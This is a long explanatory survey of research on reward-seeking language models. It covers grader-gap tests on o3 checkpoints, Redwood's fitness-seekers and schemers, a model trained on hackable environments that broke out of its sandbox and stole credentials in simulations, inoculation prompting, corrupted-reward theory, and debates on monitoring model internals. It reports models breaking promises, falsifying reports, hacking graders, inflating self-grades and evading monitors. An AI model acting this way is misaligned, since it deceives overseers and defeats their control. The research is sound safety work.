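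Averaged over those tasks, the gap grew between the early and late checkpoints for every pair that included the grader. It changed little for the other pairs, so the later model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short programming problems but uneven on longer ones. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the gap grew slightly for some pairs and stayed the same or shrank slightly for others.

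OpenAI had earlier found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task is rewarded, graded or overseen as this kind of training went on. *The grader gap* adds that the model's beliefs about the grader affected its behavior.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while the leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a tool that it needed to finish its task.

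| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the late checkpoint had aimed only to finish, it would have broken its promise in both conditions. In one transcript from the first condition, its reasoning noted that the leadership counts any broken promise as a failure and concluded that a grader running automatic tests would not count it as one. It then made the promise and broke it. The checkpoints differed in a similar way in another test, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a report.

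The copies changed their behaviour without being rewarded for acting on the new belief, like the rats that stopped pressing a lever for food that had made them ill. By that test, the grader's approval was a motivational target for the late checkpoint on these tasks.

### Checking the measurement

Nobody knows in advance what o3 is pursuing, so Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming problems, every gap favoured the authority that the copy had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's leaning towards the grader.

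They also tested two models trained by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if it has bad aims. Redwood had trained the models on programming tasks with tests that they learned to cheat. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in another open model, Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already judged that gpt-oss-120b had developed the stronger tendency to hack. The invented documents did not mention the hacks that either model had learned, so the training had done more than make the models memorise a few tricks.

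Some doubts remain about the method. The copies trained to please an authority may have learned a shallow habit, unlike any preference o3 acquired over a long training run. The documents for one authority might be more convincing than those for another, which would distort the size of a gap but not its growth between checkpoints. A gap of 0 would be hard to interpret, because the model might not have recalled the documents while it worked. The evidence for the rise over training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks.

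The gap also doesn't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training that would change its goals. Both kinds of model follow the grader while the grader has power over them. A model might even follow the grader because training had convinced it that whatever earns reward is what people really want. It could keep that belief even though the invented documents contradict it.

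### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who takes reward-seeking seriously should consider a wider range of motives. Fitness here means how well a pattern of thought survives training and the developers' choice of which model to release, and so influences what the released model does. A *fitness-seeker* pursues this influence, or a close cause of it, such as reward.

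One kind of reward-seeking model seeks high reward on the current *episode*, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another seeks a high return only from its current action. The two behave alike if there is a single reward at the end of the episode, as is usual for language models, because every action then has the same return. They behave differently if overseers also score each action separately. Redwood Research thinks the second kind might be safer, since no single action is likely to be enough to seize power, but does not rely on this because the model might cooperate with itself across actions.

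A third kind of model is motivated to be the one the company releases, and will give up reward for that. It seeks influence over the released model as an end in itself, whereas a *schemer* behaves well only to protect some long-term goal. Redwood Research thinks scheming requires an extra step of reasoning ("earn reward now because it serves my goal later") that makes no difference during training and may therefore fade.

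In principle, an *honest test* can distinguish some of these motives. Developers truthfully offer the model control over its own reward on an isolated computer, and say they will not release it unchanged if it misuses that control. A model that wants reward on the episode should take the offer, because it does not care what happens afterwards, while a model that wants to be released should decline. The main difficulty is getting the model to believe the offer.

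Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 50 produce a model with good aims, 40 a model that seeks reward on the episode and 10 a model that seeks release. If the test catches all the reward-seekers, 60 models pass, and the share that seek release rises from 10% to 17%. Training a model until it declines the offer could be worse than discarding it, because the model may learn only to distrust the test. Redwood Research worries that a company racing its competitors would train the model this way anyway.

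The motives also matter when a company uses one copy of a model to watch another. A copy that wants reward on its own episode will probably report the other's misbehaviour, because reporting earns reward. A copy that wants to stay in use might not report it, since a report could lead the company to withdraw both. These cases are idealised, and Redwood Research expects real models to have mixed motives. Even a small interest in long-term power could matter if a model found a way to pursue it without losing much reward.

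### A model trained on flawed tasks

In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. To create conditions that might produce a reward-seeker, they trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its restricted computer, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model had never made an unauthorised attack. A month earlier, OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Qi and colleagues think reward hacking in training is a plausible contributing cause of such incidents.

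In its reasoning, the model showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. When there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving, it appeared to behave well, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode. They tentatively describe it as seeking reward within the episode. This is the strongest evidence so far against Turner's prediction. But his standard is demanding, and a willingness to tamper in some tests does not by itself show that a model prefers reward over completing the task in 70% of varied cases.

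Many people were surprised that models behaved well without a grader, because earlier experiments had found that misbehaviour learned in one narrow task spreads to others. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice and praising Hitler. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (September 2026) suggests that a model trained on flawed tests may see cheating as part of passing them, and so have no need to think of itself as a villain.

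In the August 2026 essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist says that models that hack on benchmarks show no such scheming in his everyday work. He attributes their annoying quirks there to habits left over from training. A commenter disputes this, saying that evidence of reward-seeking has been growing across several models. According to Astral Codex Ten, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed a different dividing line, between automatic tests, which models can cheat outright, and rubric-based grading, where they can only flatter the grader. He suggested that models may treat human users more like rubric graders.

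Another experiment intervened directly on a model's belief about its grader. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (September 2026) describes a direction in the internal activity of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, that distinguishes prompts announcing automatic grading from those announcing a human evaluator. Pushing the model along this direction changed how often it lied, hacked its reward and chose violent actions. The researchers are confident of the effect but unsure how to interpret it.

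### Giving permission to hack

If a model's misbehaviour depends on how it understands a hack, developers may be able to reduce it by changing that understanding. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic found that a model that learned to hack in training also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. This wider misbehaviour fell sharply when the researchers told the model during training that hacking was permitted, an approach called *inoculation prompting*.

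The usual explanation is that the same reward strengthens different dispositions depending on the instructions. If a model earns reward by hacking against its instructions, training strengthens a disposition to break rules, which can show up anywhere. If the instructions allow the hack, training strengthens the disposition to follow instructions. Evans's group found something similar: a model trained to write insecure code for users who requested it for a computer security class did not misbehave elsewhere. Formally, the instructions are part of the state. The reward is the same with or without permission, but a policy trained with permission behaves differently from one trained without it in states that training did not cover.

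Højmark and colleagues call inoculation prompting a partial remedy and cite work in which certain cues could still trigger misbehaviour after such methods were used. The timing and form of the permission may matter too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites a finding that training a model on documents describing hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misbehaviour once the model had learned to hack.

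In their own experiment, they took the opposite approach and taught a model to disapprove of hacking before rewarding it for hacking. They trained gpt-oss-20b on rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded it for breaking them in further training. On one set of programming tasks that could be solved only by cheating, the original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the models trained on the rules also learned to hack. Automatic monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks than of the original model's. On text tasks unlike those in training, the models trained on the rules still hacked less than the original.

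When the reward was instead for answering disguised harmful requests, the rules only slowed the shift toward harmful answers. Halfway through training, the models with rules gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests and the original model to 82%, but by the end the rates were about equal. The models with rules reasoned that the rules did not apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference. The rules still influenced the models, which responded to the reward by making excuses for breaking them.

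The newest models hack less often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked at a rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. Models from several other companies had rates above 10%. A model that is no longer motivated to cheat would have a low rate, but so would a reward-seeker that believes graders now penalise cheating. The grader gap could help distinguish the two, but Højmark and colleagues' results come from o3 checkpoints without safety training and may not apply to models that have had it.

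## Designs that treat reward as evidence about the goal

The late o3 checkpoint followed what it believed its grader wanted, even when that meant breaking a promise. By the definitions of standard reinforcement learning, it did nothing wrong, because reward both trains the agent and defines success. Several designs separate these two roles. The agent in these designs pursues a goal it cannot observe directly, and reward is only evidence about that goal.

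### A hidden goal and a button

Let θ stand for whatever settles what is valuable, such as which of several jobs a user wants done. For each possible θ, a function u_θ gives the true value of every step. The agent starts with a probability b(θ) for each possibility and revises it after each observation o:

b(θ | o) ∝ b(θ) × P(o | s, a, s′, θ)

Here s is the old state, a the action and s′ the new state. The last term is the agent's model of its signals: how likely this signal would be if θ were true. The agent then takes the action with the highest value, averaged over all possible θ. De Font-Reaulx, whose evidentialism applies the idea to people, treats standard reinforcement learning as the special case in which the signal always equals the true value.

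Suppose an agent can press a button or sort the office post. The button always yields a signal of 10 and has a true value of 0. Sorting the post has a true value of 1 if the staff want it done and 0 if they don't, and the agent thinks the two cases are equally likely. An agent that maximises the signal presses the button, because sorting the post never yields a signal above 1.

An agent that maximises true value and knows how the button works will sort the post. Pressing the button would produce a signal of 10 whatever the staff wanted, so the last term in the formula is the same for every θ, and pressing leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. The agent expects a true value of 0 from pressing the button and 0.5 from sorting the post.

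This result depends on the agent's model of the signal. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the hypothesis that the signal is accurate and the button is worth 10. The button's expected value is then 10p, which exceeds 0.5 when p is above 5%. An agent that is 94% sure the button is worthless will therefore press it. Pressing it cannot correct the mistake, because both hypotheses predict a signal of 10 every time.

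*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* makes a general objection of this kind. When people send an agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them. No observation can refute this conclusion, and an agent that reaches it has an incentive to take control of its own reward.

### What ordinary learning needs

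An agent can also learn about a hidden goal without calculating probabilities. De Font-Reaulx gives a condition under which ordinary temporal-difference learning still arrives at the right values, at least when the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

The signal can be wrong on any one step, but it has to be right on average for every kind of step. Suppose the can-collecting robot's counter misses half the cans and counts the other half twice, so each can produces a signal of 0 or 2, averaging 1. If the learning rate shrinks over time, the robot's estimates still approach 5.26 for high charge and 4.74 for low.

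If the true goal is healthy eating but the reward signal responds to sugar, the condition fails, and more experience does not help. The button also violates the condition, and a temporal-difference learner will come to value each press at 10.

When maximising the reward signal and maximising true value lead to the same policy, treating the signal as evidence does not change what the agent does. It matters when the signal is misleading, but the agent then needs a model of how the signal relates to true value, which temporal-difference learning does not include.

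Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on AI that would learn as brains do, raised a related doubt in the comments on *Reward Function Design* (2025). A commenter had proposed an agent that gets only noisy evidence about its true goal, and argued that it would hesitate to do anything irreversible, such as shredding old files, until it knew more. Byrnes answered that a reward function is whatever fills the reward-function slot in a learning algorithm, and that what the trained agent ends up caring about is a separate question. The commenter could not name a well-known algorithm that closely fitted the proposal, but mentioned one framework with similar ideas.

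### Learning the goal from a person

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows θ, the parameters of that reward, so the robot has to infer them from what she does. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward function from behaviour, but a robot that adopted the function it inferred from someone making coffee would try to get coffee for itself. In the cooperative version, the robot always tries to maximise the human's reward as it learns more about that reward from her behaviour.

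In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items in any mixture while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she makes the items she likes best, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot, which began by treating every θ as equally likely, concludes that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more.

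When both play as well as possible, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that engineers should expect people to teach robots instead of simply showing them expert behaviour. In their simulations of a robot learning to navigate a grid, with 500 randomly chosen goals, the robot did better after demonstrations chosen to teach than after expert ones.

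The robot still needs to know why she made one of each. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that what a robot learns from an action depends on its model of the human's whole policy. If she wanted only staples but made one of each out of habit, the robot would make 50 of each, which would be worth 50 to her instead of 90.

These designs can also require a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single planner can find the best pair of policies by tracking the state of the world and the robot's beliefs about θ. This is much easier than solving such games in general, but it assumes that somebody can program both players, which they call infeasible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) adds that finding the best joint strategy is intractable in general, even when the players share a goal. Most early experiments used about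 ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handled about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals with methods that build on game-playing programs, but without a proof that the assistant plays optimally.

Researchers have begun to apply the framework to conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that treats the user's intent, written in ordinary language, as θ. The agent deducts a penalty for each question the user has to read and answer, and for each wrong action. Suppose it is 70% sure that a user wants a report in French rather than English, the right version is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the penalty for a question is 0.1. The expected value is 0.7 if it acts at once and 0.9 if it asks, so it asks. At 95% it would act without asking. The agent therefore has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident, whether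 or not it is right.

Most language models trained on human ratings use only part of this design, because the reward model outputs its estimate as a single score, with no measure of uncertainty.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes treating even a hand-written reward function as evidence about what the engineer wants. Suppose she rewards the can robot for every can it collects and tests it in an office where all the cans are empty. The robot would behave the same way there whether she wanted it to collect any can or only empty ones, so her reward function does not reveal which she meant. In a building where people leave half-full cans on their desks, the robot should consider both goals possible and leave those cans alone. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that this method reduced the chance of reward hacking in experiments.

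### Faulty signals

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask how well any agent can do when its reward signal may be wrong. In their model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the two differ in some states. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

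If the reward signal can be faulty in any way, no agent can be sure of doing well. Every world has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the faults change so that the agent observes the same signals. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so it can't do well in both. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

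An agent that merely treats the signal as evidence can still do badly when the faults are limited. Suppose that at most two states are faulty, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and good states are plentiful. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that looks best given its prior beliefs, but its observations don't rule out that this state is faulty. With 100 risky states, its average regret can reach 0.99 per step, the same as for an agent that maximises the signal. This is a worst case, and a designer with good knowledge of the likely faults could do better.

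The agent has a better chance of finding the true rewards if it can learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two rooms, the signal for the first is 0 and for the second 1, and at most one room has a faulty sensor. An ordinary learner gets a room's signal only while in that room, so the true rewards could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. If each room also gives a signal about the other, and the signals agree, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, since any other answer would require both sensors to be faulty. In general, the agent can find a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than twice as many states as could be faulty. If at most three states are faulty, for instance, seven are enough, because at least four of them must be right.

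A second source of evidence can also keep an agent from choosing the button. Suppose the agent starts out 99% sure that the button's signal works, thinks one button in a thousand is worth 10 and the rest 0, and knows that a broken signal always shows 10. If it presses the button once and sees 10, it should put the probability that the button is worth 10 at only 9%, because broken signals are more common than such valuable buttons. The button's expected value is still 0.9, more than the post's. If the agent then asks a colleague who is right 95% of the time, and she says the button is worthless, the probability falls to about 0.5% and the agent goes back to the post.

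Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent could do this kind of checking using stories, which can be told anywhere about any situation, or careful human evaluations that it receives once it is back in the laboratory. They consider cooperative inverse reinforcement learning a borderline case, since the robot sees only what the human does in the present situation. If a fault makes the robot misread the human's actions in one state, it may conclude that she likes that state and stay there. Such traps are harder to construct for this robot than for an agent that receives reward directly. Checking requires more human effort, and people's judgements can also be wrong.

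*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) had language models grade their own work without an independent check, and the models inflated the grades when their reward depended on them. The self-grading procedure was the same in every condition, so the inflation came from the models' control over their reward. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes a way to remove this incentive in theory, using a constraint on the agent's actions that is defined in terms of the agent's own beliefs.

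An agent with no other source of evidence can still avoid optimising too hard. A *quantiliser* picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, rather than seeking the highest. Everitt and colleagues tested one in a grid with four tiles truly worth 0.9 and one faulty tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. An ordinary learner averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. The quantiliser's average true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, though it varied widely between runs because an unlucky draw left the agent on the faulty tile. With only one good tile, the best average was 0.38, so the method needs good options to outnumber faulty ones. The general version also needs too much data and memory to be practical.

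### Rewards that depend on thoughts

All these checks concern the agent's actions or the state of the world. Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that this leaves a gap. He calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. The can counter, MENACE's beads and the reward models that score a language model's text all fit this definition.

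Byrnes argues that overseers can punish only the thefts they notice, so a penalty for stealing is the same reward function as a penalty for getting caught stealing. As with the button, the signals fit both hypotheses about the goal. Suppose each theft earns 2, but half the rooms have cameras, and a theft there also incurs a penalty of 10. An agent that can't tell the rooms apart loses 3 per theft on average and learns not to steal. One that can tell them apart learns to steal where there is no camera, and a larger penalty doesn't change that. Byrnes expects a capable agent trained like this to cooperate only while someone is watching, and eventually to look for a chance to copy itself out of the laboratory and gather resources.

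Overseers could stage opportunities to misbehave and punish the agent for taking them. Byrnes replies that a prisoner whom guards have caught several times still wants to escape, but gets better at judging when he can. Another objection is that "never steal" is a simpler rule to learn than "never steal unless unobserved". Byrnes points out that programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man unless they are blue. However, those programs had plenty of practice with blue ghosts, and an agent would likewise need some experience of misbehaving without being caught. Byrnes thinks this is inevitable because no overseer catches everything.

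He concedes that the argument is not conclusive, since learning algorithms often miss strategies that would raise reward. The argument is also about future systems that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning and can plan far ahead. He says that training on human ratings makes small changes to a model that got its abilities elsewhere. He is more worried about training on automatically checked tasks, which has already produced models that lie and cheat.

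Byrnes takes people as evidence that other reward functions are possible. He imagines a powerful being that offers your spouse a bubble tea if you let it destroy a distant planet of happy aliens, and nobody will ever know. He thinks people would refuse, even though no one could punish them for accepting, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant, which on his account means it triggers a negative reward. Similarly, for someone afraid of spiders, the thought of a spider is unpleasant. If only the sight of one were, closing your eyes would bring relief, and you would learn not to worry about spiders you can't see.

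Byrnes suggests that the brain has a detector that learns to recognise other people when they are physically present. When nobody is there, the detector stops learning but keeps responding to thoughts about people. A person therefore does not unlearn compassion for absent friends, much as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner kept its internal reward after the caregiver left. People also get a small reward from imagining a friend's approval, which he connects with pride, so they can feel good about what they are doing now whether or not anyone finds out.

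In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes locates such innate drives mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and *Social drives 1* argues that understanding how the social ones work could help make advanced AI safe. His account is a hypothesis about the brain, not yet a design that anyone could program. A reward function that responds to thoughts is also not necessarily safe. Curiosity is one such reward, and Byrnes thinks it makes AI harder to align.

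### Training on a model's internals

In a machine, a reward that depends on thoughts would require a way to read them. Byrnes's essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) discusses the main objection to this, which he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, two writers on AI risk. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds a deceptive thought, training will favour honest thoughts, but also deceptive thoughts that the detector misses. Developers would then lose the tool they most need for finding out what the model is doing.

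Byrnes agrees that this is a good reason not to train today's language models in the obvious way. He thinks the brain mostly avoids the problem because it stores beliefs and desires separately. Reward changes what a person wants but does not directly change the beliefs that the compassion circuit reads, so it does not push those beliefs into a form the circuit cannot recognise. He later corrected this account, adding that if someone already has two ways of deceiving others and only one triggers the alarm, reward will still teach them to use the other.

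Human compassion does fail in roughly this way. Someone overwhelmed by other people's anger may learn to direct their attention so that the anger no longer upsets them, while still understanding that those people are angry. Byrnes acknowledges that human social drives are less reliably kind than they seem in theory, and that the approach may not work for AI at all.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a partial test in a language model. The researchers used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to reward the model for retracting or correcting statements it had made up. The complete system reduced such statements by 58% when it generated 32 candidates and kept the best. Training on the probes accounts for only part of this reduction, because the system also included a monitor that prompted the model to fix its mistakes. The probes read the original model's activity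 as it processed the trained model's text, so training did not directly change the activity they read. But the reward therefore depended on the trained model's text rather than its internal activity, which makes the method closer to a better reward model than to Byrnes's proposal.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends further experiments of this kind. Opponents fear that leading AI companies would use the technique to make their models more capable, which would make auditors' tools for detecting scheming unreliable. The essay argues that this is less likely than they think, partly because the companies would have to rebuild highly optimised training systems.
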